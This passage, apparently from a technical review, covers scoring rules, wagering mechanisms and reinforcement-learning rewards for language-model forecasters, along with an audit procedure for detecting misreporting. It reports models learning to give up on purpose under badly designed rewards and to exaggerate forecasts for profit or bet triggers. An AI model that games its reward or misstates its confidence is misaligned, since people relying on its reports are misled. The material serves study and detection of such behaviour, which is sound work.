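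The weighted draw in the table is a simple rule of this kind. It draws one winner at the end, with each forecaster's chance proportional to e raised to the power of 0.1 times its total Brier reward. A single question can barely change the odds, so the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score on that question. In the example, the best report for a belief of 0.60 stays within about half a percentage point of 0.60, provided the events are independent. A multiplier larger than 0.1 would identify the better forecaster sooner but allow bigger distortions.

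In a contest with many entrants and at least a thousand independent questions, a much better chance of picking the right winner seems worth half a point of possible distortion. With only 100 questions, neither method can distinguish two similar forecasters, so an organiser who wants honest reports would do better to divide the money by score.

### When past scores set future influence

Some schemes reward good forecasting with influence. An organiser that combines several models' forecasts might give more weight to the models that have done well, and their owners may value that weight because it brings them reputation or business. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues show in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) that the usual method of updating the weights encourages misreporting.

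That method, called multiplicative weights, starts every forecaster with the same weight. After each outcome, the organiser multiplies each forecaster's weight by 1 − η × squared error, where the step size η sets how fast weights change. The organiser then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1.

Dividing each forecaster's weight by the total creates an incentive to exaggerate, as dividing the scores did in the lottery. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.50 and its ten rivals all report 0. If the event happens, the rivals lose much of their weight and the total shrinks, so each unit of weight the forecaster has kept is a larger share of the total. Its accuracy therefore matters more if the event happens than if it doesn't. Its best report is about 0.62 with η = 0.5 and about 0.52 with η = 0.1.

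Freeman and colleagues replace the division with a weighted-score pool. Each forecaster stakes a fraction η of its current weight, and the pool redistributes the stakes according to score. The new weight is

old weight × (1 − η × (own squared error − weighted average squared error)).

The weights add up to 1 without being divided by their total, and a forecaster's new weight is a linear function of its own squared error, so it maximizes its expected weight by reporting what it believes. In the example with η = 0.5, an honest forecaster expects its weight to rise from 9.1% to 10.1%. Staking only a fraction of the weight is essential, because a forecaster that staked all of it could lose nearly all of it on one bad forecast and take a long time to recover.

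The method also has "no regret", meaning the organiser's average error eventually comes close to that of the best single forecaster. With K forecasters and T questions, the organiser's total squared error exceeds the best forecaster's by at most 2√(T ln K) on average. For ten forecasters and 1,000 questions, this worst-case bound is 0.096 per question, far more than the differences between leading AI forecasters. On data from a FiveThirtyEight prediction contest, the new method did almost as well as multiplicative weights, but another standard algorithm, Hedge, did better.

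A second version is for organisers who can consult only one forecaster per question, which may be useful when each query to a model costs money. It learns more slowly because the organiser doesn't see what the others would have said.

Both guarantees apply to forecasters that care only about their weight on the next question. An owner who plans ahead may have other incentives, because today's outcome changes the rivals' weights and therefore what the forecaster can gain tomorrow. Freeman and colleagues adapt Witkowski's lottery method for such owners. The adapted version keeps reports honest, and its regret diminished in simulations, but the paper doesn't prove that it always does. Frongillo's group later proved a no-regret guarantee for the approximately honest algorithms described above when forecasters plan ahead.

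### WALLA: stakes that measure an expected advantage

In the weighted-score pool, a good stake is all or nothing, so it gives an organiser little help in deciding how much weight each forecast deserves. Luo and colleagues designed WALLA, short for "advantage-aligned wagering mechanisms for LLM aggregation", to make the stake informative. Each language model submits a forecast and a stake, w, and the organiser averages the forecasts using the stakes as weights. After the outcome, a model receives

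w × (own score − baseline − c × w).

The baseline depends only on the other models' forecasts and stakes, and c is a positive constant. Unlike the weighted-score pool, this payout leaves the model's own score out of the baseline and adds a charge on large stakes that grows with the square of the stake.

For any positive stake, the model's forecast affects only its own score, so its best forecast is its belief. The proof doesn't need to assume immutable beliefs. The result holds even if the model would learn something from its rivals' forecasts, because its score is now multiplied only by its own stake.

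Let A be the amount by which the model expects to beat the baseline. Its expected payout is wA − cw², which is highest at

w = A/(2c),

or at zero if A is negative. Luo and colleagues set c to 1/2, which makes the best stake equal to A. Against rivals who all report 0.50, a model that believes 0.60 expects an advantage of 0.01 and should stake 0.01. A model that believes 0.90 should stake 0.16, which gives it sixteen times the weight.

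A stake therefore measures the model's confidence in its forecast, which may be misplaced. If the second model is overconfident and the true probability is 0.60, it loses about 0.026 on average, but it has already pulled the combined forecast towards 0.90. These losses give its developer a reason to improve its calibration or lower its stakes over time.

The baseline has two versions, with the same trade-off as the earlier pools. WALLA I uses the weighted average of the other models' scores, so a model can profit without risk from their disagreement. If its rivals forecast 0.2 and 0.8, it would report 0.5, stake 0.09 and earn a guaranteed 0.004. WALLA II uses the score of the others' average forecast, which removes the riskless profit but lets a model gain when a rival improves.

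Neither version balances its budget. With scores between 0 and 1, the organiser can lose up to 1/(4c) per question, or 0.50 at c = 1/2, however many models take part. It loses almost that much if one model stakes 1 and gives the correct outcome probability 1, while its only rival stakes almost nothing and gives a wrong outcome probability 1.

Luo and colleagues describe c as the organiser's way to limit this loss, but it only changes the size of the payments. If the organiser doubles c, every model's best stake and every payout halve. The relative weights stay the same, so the combined forecast doesn't change. The organiser can therefore make the loss as small as it likes, but only by reducing what the models earn for being accurate.

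#### The experiments with language models

The experiments used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and two medical models, Aloe and BioMistral. Luo and colleagues left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one. The network took the model's internal state after it had processed a question and used it to set a stake. Each network learned from its own model's payouts, without access to the other models' forecasts.

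In one test, several copies of Aloe answered yes-or-no questions about medical research, and only one randomly chosen copy saw the relevant abstract. With eight copies, WALLA I answered 87.1% correctly, compared with 67.2% for a plain average. A single copy with the abstract scores 87.6%, so relying on the stakes worked almost as well as knowing which copy had seen it.

The only forecasting test used invented events whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. The evidence moved the answer from a confident 10% or 90% towards 50%, so the model that had the evidence was the least confident. Methods that give more weight to confident models therefore fail on this test. The table shows the combined forecast's average distance from the correct probability, in percentage points. The centralised network had access to the internal states of all the models.

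| Method | 4 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by confidence | 44.0 | 44.6 |
| Plain average | 33.0 | 40.8 |
| WALLA I | 8.7 | 24.0 |
| Centralised network | 6.5 | 7.9 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that WALLA matches centralised methods, but with twelve models its error was three times that of the centralised methods. The informed model always had the highest stake. In theory the eleven uninformed models should have staked nothing, but each apparently staked a little, and together they seem to have held more than half of the weight.

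With four different models and no private information, the gains were modest. On medical exam questions, WALLA I answered 81.2% correctly, compared with 79.8% for the best single model and 82.7% for the centralised network. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, it scored 86.8%, slightly below Gemma 2 alone at 87.2%. Calibrating the models' forecasts beforehand helped most when one model had a relevant abstract and another had an irrelevant one, raising accuracy from 81.2% to 87.2%, compared with 84.4% for the uncalibrated centralised network.

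The learned stakes were also some way from optimal. On MMLU, all four models lost money on average, two of them by more than the margin of error, although a model can always break even by staking nothing. The training method may have contributed. Luo and colleagues note that it pushes stakes towards zero less strongly than training directly on the payout would, which encourages models to keep participating.

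None of these experiments tested strategic misreporting, because the forecasts were the unchanged models' output probabilities and only the stakes could change in response to the payouts. The proof is therefore the only evidence that the payouts encourage honest forecasts, and it assumes that a model's owner wants nothing except the payout. An owner who also gains from moving the combined forecast, for example by trading on the same event, could submit a false forecast with a large stake and accept the loss.

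## Training and prompting models with combined rewards

The payouts in the WALLA experiments changed only the stakes, not the language models. A developer can also change a model by using the payout as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, a program calculates a reward for each, and an algorithm makes answers like those with higher rewards more likely. If exaggerated reports receive higher rewards on average, they become more common.

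The training algorithm receives the reward for the actual outcome, not the expected reward. Suppose 60% of a large set of similar questions resolve Yes, and the model's reports vary between 0.50, 0.60 and 0.90. When the event happens, 0.90 earns the best Brier reward (−0.01). When it doesn't, 0.50 does (−0.25). A report of 0.60 never earns the best reward on any single question, but it has the best average, −0.24 against −0.25 for 0.50 and −0.33 for 0.90. Training therefore favours 0.60 only after enough questions, and it does so because 60% of such events happen, whether or not the model has any belief about that.

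### Paying for correct answers and honest confidence

Developers often train models to reason by paying 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a sound answer, and the model's stated confidence earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier reward. The model gives an answer and a probability r that this answer is correct, and it receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it is right and −r² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

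p² − (r − p)².

An earlier section used this same payment to encourage honest project recommendations, and here it applies to the model's own answers. The best confidence to report is r = p, which gives an expected payment of p². Because p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

Damani and colleagues tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test of reasoning over several documents, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs to make many answers uncertain. The table includes an alternative that takes more compute, in which a second model learns to judge the first one's answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

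| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, as it would if it gave nearly 100% confidence to every answer. Adding the Brier term removed almost all of the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tests, the model trained with the Brier term still had a calibration error of 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

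The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. The model trained with the combined reward normally wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

### When a wrong answer pays better

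The bonus for correctness has to be large enough, because under a Brier reward alone the model can get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

Doubling the Brier term brings part of this problem back. An honest answer then earns p − 2p(1 − p) on average, or −0.12 when p is 0.3, while a deliberately wrong answer still earns 0. The wrong answer earns more whenever p is below 0.5. If a log score replaces the Brier term, an honest answer with p = 0.5 earns about −0.19 on average, and the wrong answer earns more whenever p is below about 0.65.

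An honest answer earns the bonus times p, plus G(p), where G is the curve from the first section. A score is safe if this total always rises with p, which requires that the slope of G never fall below minus the bonus. For the Brier reward the slope is 2p − 1, which is never below −1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the log score the slope is ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no lower limit, so no bonus is enough for answers that are very unlikely to be right.

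*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that models do learn to give up. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B after training with different rewards. The HotpotQA questions are again missing some of their sources, and DeepMath and BigMath contain mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
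|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness plus twice Brier | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus log | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some models simply answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell proportionally more on hard questions, as the theory predicts.

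The theory is worse at predicting how often a model will give up. With the doubled Brier term, the model should have given up on most hard BigMath questions, since its chance of success averaged only about 32%, yet it kept answering them. On easy DeepMath questions its chance of success averaged 53%, so some must have been worth attempting, but it gave up on virtually all of them. One good training run therefore doesn't show that a badly designed reward is harmless.

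A log score is usable if its weight is small and the model can't report extreme confidence. Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate failure with a weight of about 0.19. At that weight, giving up a little accuracy for a better confidence score can raise the combined reward only when the chance of success is below about 0.5%.

### Training on real events

A forecasting model doesn't have to choose an answer, so it can be trained with the Brier reward alone. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and later on 100,000 more generated by a program. They gave the model each question once, in date order, with news headlines from before the forecast date.

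When the model failed to give a valid probability, it received a score of −1 in training, the same as for a forecast of 0% or 100% that turns out wrong. An honest forecast has an expected score of at least −0.25 under the model's own probability, so the model had nothing to gain by not answering. In the final evaluation, a missing answer counted as a squared error of 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

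On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. Turtel and colleagues then simulated buying one contract per question on the side each forecast favoured, at the last quoted price plus one cent. The trained model's forecasts made $52 on an outlay of $433, and o1's made $39. Profit played no part in the training reward. Almost all of it came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents. Even the untrained model's forecasts made money, so it may not have been possible to trade at some of the quoted prices.

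A proper score can also reward a model for finding better evidence. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search a news archive and forecast the same events on several dates. Training reduced the model's squared error, summed over all possible answers, from 0.731 to 0.626. To find out why, the researchers had several models make forecasts from the articles collected by the trained and untrained versions. The trained version's articles lowered the error by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. When both versions were given the same articles, the trained version's error was about 0.06 lower. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities more accurately.

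Some developers avoid the noise in outcomes by training on market prices. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tested how much this noise interferes with learning. Levy turned the answers to arithmetic problems into probabilities, drew a yes or no from each, and trained on the draws. One training run ended closer to a model trained on the exact answers, and another ended closer to a model that had learned only the answer format. Levy then rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for matching the prices of 512 busy Polymarket questions, and it came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

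Such a reward is highest when the report equals the price, regardless of the evidence. It may be an easy way to train a small model to give sensible probabilities, but it also penalises every disagreement with the market, including correct ones.

### Why equally proper scores train different models

Under every strictly proper score, the best report is the forecaster's honest probability, but scores differ in how much they penalise other reports. Training stops after a limited number of steps, so a model can end up with errors that its score barely penalises.

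In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper scores, using the same 7,076 questions and settings each time. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by √(r² + (1 − r)²). Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) penalises misreports most in the lower part of the scale and Beta(8,8) in the middle. The table shows the results on 965 new questions.

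| Training reward | Squared error | Calibration error | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 2,692 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 663 |

All five improved on the untrained model, but Beta(8,8) barely improved its calibration. Beta(8,8) penalizes a small misreport near 10% less than a thousandth as much as the same misreport near 50%. Only 27% of the training questions resolved Yes, so many honest forecasts were probably in the range where it penalizes errors almost not at all.

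Each row comes from one training run, so the gap between Brier and log is too small to matter. When Turtel and colleagues repeated those two conditions with three random seeds, the differences in overall performance changed with the seed, but a difference in the kind of error persisted. According to a statistical model of the forecasts, the Brier-trained versions drew more information from the evidence, while the log-trained versions were less noisy. Someone who can average many forecasts may prefer the Brier version, because averaging reduces noise.

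A proper score can also penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence. One of the rewards that Tan and colleagues tested gives a model that reports probability r a reward of r for a correct answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. If the true probability p of a correct answer is 0.8, the best report is 0.8. Reporting 0.9 lowers the expected reward by 0.039, while reporting 0.7 lowers it by 0.019. Under the Brier reward, either error lowers it by 0.01. In most of their tests, rewards that penalised overconfidence more heavily produced less overconfident models. A developer who can't train a model to perfect calibration can therefore influence whether it errs towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

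### Normalising rewards within a group

A model trained on a proper score can still learn to exaggerate if the training algorithm rescales the score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. In its original form, it also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

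Subtracting the average is harmless when each reward depends only on its own answer, because it makes the expected update slightly smaller without changing its direction. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the direction. Suppose 60% of similar events happen, and the model samples two reports, 0.55 and 0.65. If the event happens, 0.65 scores 0.08 more than 0.55. If it doesn't, 0.65 scores 0.12 less. The average gain, 0.6 × 0.08, equals the average loss, 0.4 × 0.12, so training should leave the model centred on 0.60. With two answers per group, division makes the two gaps the same size, so even under a proper score only the order of the two scores matters. The report of 0.65 scores higher 60% of the time and lower by the same amount the rest of the time, so training moves the model's reports upward.

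In large groups, as Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, the algorithm in effect divides the weight of each outcome by the spread of rewards under that outcome. When the reports cluster narrowly around r, it follows for any smooth, strictly proper score that training aims at the odds

q/(1 − q) × r/(1 − r),

where q is the share of such events that happen. If q is 0.60 and the reports cluster around 0.60, the target is 0.69. Once the reports reach 0.69, the target moves to 0.77, and so on towards 1. If q is below 0.50, the reports run towards 0 instead.

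Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in a simulation with known probabilities, where normalised training produced the highest allowed report for every event with a probability above 50% and the lowest for every event below. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the miscalibration.

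Forecasting models show the same effect. In the 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with normalisation, compared with 7.9% without it. The model trained without normalisation sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for invalid text. Ye and colleagues found that normalisation worsened the Brier and log scores but not accuracy. It made forecasts too extreme in their experiments, but they also proved that with more than two possible answers it can flatten the probabilities or shift them between answers.

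The simplest fix is to leave out the division, as the later study of five scores did. But even subtracting the average can cause trouble if a reward depends on the other answers in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that the algorithm then favours answers that lower the rewards of the rest. Suppose a developer encourages varied forecasts by adding a bonus for the distance between them. With two answers per group, both receive the same bonus, so subtracting the average removes it, while with eight answers, three-sevenths of its effect remains.

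A bonus for beating the rest of the group has the opposite problem. Such bonuses always add up to the same total, so they can't raise the group's average reward, but the algorithm still trains the model to win them, which teaches it to exaggerate its forecasts.

Gao and colleagues showed the distortion with a reward meant to make a model's answers match the spread of opinion in human surveys. With two answers per group, GRPO made the model give the majority answer almost every time, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Their corrected algorithm, which credits each answer with the change it makes to the whole group's reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

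### Training on profit

No published study appears to have trained a model on prediction-market profit, alone or combined with a score, and then measured its calibration. The closest studies use market performance to train models for tasks other than estimating the probability of an event. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a model to choose one of five stock recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy, and bases the reward on how the stock performs relative to the market. *Alpha-R1* (2025) uses market performance to train a model that selects trading signals.

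*KellyBench* (2026) is a betting environment that rewards a model after each day of matches with the change in the logarithm of its bankroll. The best strategy is Kelly betting, so a well-trained model's stakes should reveal how its probabilities compare with the odds. But the reward doesn't depend on any probability the model writes down, so training gives it no incentive to make that probability accurate.

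The earlier results imply how training on a reward that combines a score and profit should change a model's reports. If 60% of similar events happen, the price is 0.50 and λ is 1, reports should move towards 0.70 under the proportional stake and stay at 0.60 under a fixed stake.

The fixed stake is less safe in training than in theory, because a model's reports vary from one sample to the next. Suppose 52% of similar events happen, the price is 0.50, and the reports are normally distributed around their average with a standard deviation of 0.05. With a $1 stake and λ = 1, the expected reward is highest when the average report is about 0.59. An average that high keeps most reports from falling below 0.50 and triggering a bet that loses on average. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the best average is about 0.55, and the exaggeration disappears only if training removes the variation.

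A developer who wants a profitable agent can train its forecasting model on a proper score alone, rather than on profit, and tune the trading rules separately. The agent design in *Beyond Forecasting* allows this because fixed rules outside the language model's prompt limit stakes and losses.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes using profit as a penalty, by training a model against a second network that looks for trades with a guaranteed profit at the model's stated probabilities. For example, if a model gives probabilities of 0.70 and 0.60 to two answers that can't both be right, a trader can sell a contract on each for a total of 1.30 and never pay out more than 1. This penalty would discourage the contradictory confidences that Damani and colleagues observed, but it wouldn't make the probabilities accurate, because consistent probabilities can still be wrong. A model that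 gives a 90% chance of rain in a desert and a 10% chance of no rain offers no guaranteed profit. The proposal therefore also scores the model on some questions with a proper scoring rule.

### Stakes in the prompt

A developer can also describe a payment scheme in a model's prompt without training the model on it. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, asked three models to predict whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. In one condition, they only predicted yes or no. In the other, they also bet between 1 and 100,000 units of a fictional currency on each prediction at even odds, starting with 1,000,000 units and instructions to maximise their final balance.

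The models were right 79.1% of the time without bets and 81.5% with them. Each figure averages nine runs, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.089). The betting models improved more over the four rounds, partly because they started lower. Their accuracy rose from 75.3% to 87.2%, while the others' rose from 79.4% to 82.3%.

The size of the bets was more informative.

| Stake | Number of bets | Correct |
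|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

These stakes are useful partly because the models didn't do what the prompt asked. Total stakes in a round couldn't exceed the current balance. To maximise its expected balance, a model should have staked close to the maximum on each of the ten or so predictions it was surest of in the first round, and a single unit on each of the others. Instead, about four-fifths of all stakes were between 1,001 and 40,000. The models behaved more like cautious gamblers, so a designer can't assume that a model will respond to a payment described in a prompt as a risk-neutral forecaster would.

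The pilot can't show whether stakes make probabilities more honest, because the models never stated any. Besides having an incentive, the betting models had to think about their confidence and saw their balance after each round, either of which might have helped on its own. A third condition in which models stated a probability, with no mention of money, would have helped to separate these effects.

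No one appears to have published a test of how models' probabilities change when they are told they are competing for first place. Suppose a model believes an event has a probability of 0.60 and learns that its only rival has reported 0.70. In theory, its best reply is to report 0.60 if it is paid by Brier score, and slightly more than 0.70 if there is a prize for first place. A model that reported 0.60 both times might be honest regardless of the payment, or it might not have treated the prize as real. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, note that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation.

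## Testing whether reports are honest

Because nobody can observe a model's belief, an auditor has to test its reports indirectly. One way is to change the payment, hold everything else fixed and see whether the reports change. This detects misreporting that the payment causes, but misses a model that misreports in the same way under every payment.

It is reasonable to treat a strong model's belief as a quantity that its reports measure with some error. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 kinds of prompt about medical screening, a party game with hidden roles, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision or a bet at stated odds. For the most capable models, a single number inferred from one kind of answer predicted the others well, and stated probabilities were good measures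 of that number. Weaker models answered equivalent questions differently when the framing changed, so a change in their reports may not be a response to incentives.

### Step 1: Ask the same questions under both payments

The auditor asks for each forecast twice, once with payment by score alone and once with the combined payment, in fresh contexts so that the model can't see its earlier answer. Both prompts should contain the same evidence and market price. If only the combined prompt shows the price, reports may move towards it and hide any exaggeration. If the model searches the web separately each time, new information could explain a difference between the two reports, so the auditor should save one set of search results and use it in both prompts.

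Merely mentioning money can also change a model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B for probabilities about stock returns. Its answers became less consistent with one another when the prompt added that the user had savings in the company, or that the user's phone battery was at 70%. The auditor therefore needs a placebo prompt, which describes the same trading profit but says that the organiser has already set the bets and the model's report won't change them. The model gains nothing by misreporting under the placebo, so if the placebo changes its reports, the wording is responsible.

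To test the effect of training, the auditor trains copies of one model on the same questions in the same order, some with the score as the reward and others with the combined payment. The auditor repeats the training several times with each reward, because results vary by chance. The training algorithm shouldn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, because doing so can cause exaggeration by itself.

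In a live contest, the developer would notice if the organiser asked for every forecast twice, so the organiser can randomly assign each question to one of the two payments and announce the payment with the question. If the reports are honest, their average distance from the price should be the same in both groups.

### Step 2: Measure how far reports move from the price

Under the proportional stake, the best report is q + λ(q − m), which is 1 + λ times as far from the price m as the belief q is. If the score-only report equals the belief, regressing the combined report's distance from the price on the score-only report's distance should give a slope of 1 + λ, compared with 1 for an honest forecaster.

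The table contains invented data for eight questions, with λ = 0.5 and a predicted slope of 1.5.

| Question (invented) | Price | Score only | Placebo | Combined payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| G | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
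| H | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

For step 1, the auditor compares the columns' average distances from the price, which are 8.5 percentage points under the score alone, 8.1 under the placebo and 12.6 under the combined payment.

For step 2, the auditor first leaves out question G, because its predicted report is 1.02 and a probability can't exceed 1. The auditor should choose which questions to leave out by the predicted report, not the actual one, because dropping every report that reached 0 or 1 would bias the slope. On the other seven questions, the slope is 1.48, with a 95% interval from 1.37 to 1.58. The placebo's slope is 0.95, with an interval that includes 1. These invented reports are therefore consistent with deliberate exaggeration, though real ones would be much noisier.

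Overconfidence is the main innocent explanation for a slope above 1, since a prompt about trading might make a model overconfident. But overconfidence pushes reports away from 50%, whereas the combined payment pushes them away from the price. On questions C and F, the score-only report lies between the price and 50%, so moving away from the price means moving towards 50%. The combined payment moved both reports in that direction, which overconfidence wouldn't do. The auditor can also vary λ. Exaggeration for profit should produce slopes of 1.5 at λ = 0.5 and 2 at λ = 1, while overconfidence caused by the trading prompt should produce the same slope at both.

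Random error in the score-only reports can hide exaggeration. If its standard deviation is half that of the true distances, every slope shrinks by a fifth. An honest model then has a slope of 0.8, and a model that exaggerates at λ = 0.25 has a slope of 1, so it looks honest. Repeating the same prompt may not reveal this error, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical across Andrews and Sarkar's five passes. A better method is to ask each score-only question in two different wordings. The auditor then divides the covariance between the combined distance and the first wording's distance by the covariance between the two wordings' distances. If the two wordings' errors are unrelated, this gives the correct slope.

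The predicted slope depends on the betting rule. It is 1 for a fixed stake or an automated market maker, and 1 + λ/(2m(1 − m)) for a Kelly stake paid as money. Because the Kelly slope varies with the market price m, the auditor should compare questions with similar prices. If the regression line misses zero (reports are too high even where the forecaster agrees with the market), the forecaster may hold contracts of its own or may just lean towards Yes. Asking about the opposite event helps to tell which, because a forecaster that leans towards Yes will overstate the probability of both events.

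### Step 3: Look for reports just past a betting threshold

If the organiser bets only when a report differs from the price by more than 0.05, a forecaster whose honest probability is closer to the price may report just past that threshold to trigger a bet. The auditor can count the reports within 0.01 of the threshold on each side. Honest reports should split about evenly, perhaps with slightly more on the side nearer the price. If both sides were equally likely, 30 or more of 40 reports would fall on the far side about one time in a thousand.

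Bunching can also come from rounding. At a price of 0.50, the threshold is 0.55, a round number that a forecaster might choose anyway. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested a prompt that tells models not to favour round numbers. To rule out rounding, the organiser can randomly set the gap between price and threshold at 0.043 on some questions and 0.067 on others. If the cluster moves with the threshold, rounding can't explain it.

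### Step 4: Check calibration where the forecaster and the market disagree

The first three steps don't need outcomes. Once events resolve, the auditor can also check whether they happen as often as the reports imply. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the average squared error into three parts:

squared error = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

To calculate them, the auditor sorts the forecasts into groups with similar reports.

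- **Uncertainty** is the share of all events that happen times the share that don't. It depends only on the questions.
- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between a group's report and the share of its events that happen. Despite the name, lower is better.
- **Resolution** is the average squared gap between the share of a group's events that happen and the share for all questions. Higher is better, because it means that the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones.

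Suppose half of a set of questions resolve Yes, and the forecaster sorts them into two equal groups.

| Reports | Share that happen | Uncertainty | Reliability | Resolution | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 60% and 40% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 60% and 40% | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 70% and 30% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The second forecaster exaggerates the first one's beliefs, which worsens reliability and leaves resolution unchanged. The third has better information, which raises resolution. An auditor who sees bolder reports under the combined payment can use this difference to tell exaggeration from new information.

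Reliability alone is a poor measure of a forecaster. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become Pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance has perfect reliability. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. The second forecaster has worse reliability, because 20% of the cardinals given a 10% chance won, but its mean squared error is lower (0.0085 against 0.0099).

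Exaggeration under the proportional stake grows with the edge, so the auditor should focus on the largest disagreements with the price. If the forecaster's beliefs are well calibrated, the event rate should lie 1/(1 + λ) of the way from the price to the report. At λ = 1 and a price of 0.50, 60% of events with a report of 0.70 should happen. The auditor needs about 140 resolved questions with that report for an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall from 70%.

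Overconfidence alone can produce the same pattern. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely, and that Qwen-32B was close to certain about events that happened only half the time. GPT-5.5 (B)'s forecasts, discussed earlier, would have been most accurate if moved to about a quarter of the way from the price to the reported probability. Exaggeration at λ = 3 would produce the same result, but Gu and colleagues only simulated the bets, so the model had no profit to gain. Overconfidence should also appear when forecasters are paid by score alone, so evidence of exaggeration for profit would be a calibration gap that widens under the combined payment.

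The auditor should also compare questions with similar prices, because a forecaster can look more or less honest depending on the kinds of market in which it disagrees with the price. In *TimeSeek* (2026), when a Claude model's forecast differed from the market price by more than 0.20, the model was right 80.9% of the time if the price was within 0.10 of 0.50, but only 19.8% of the time if the price was within 0.10 of 0 or 1.

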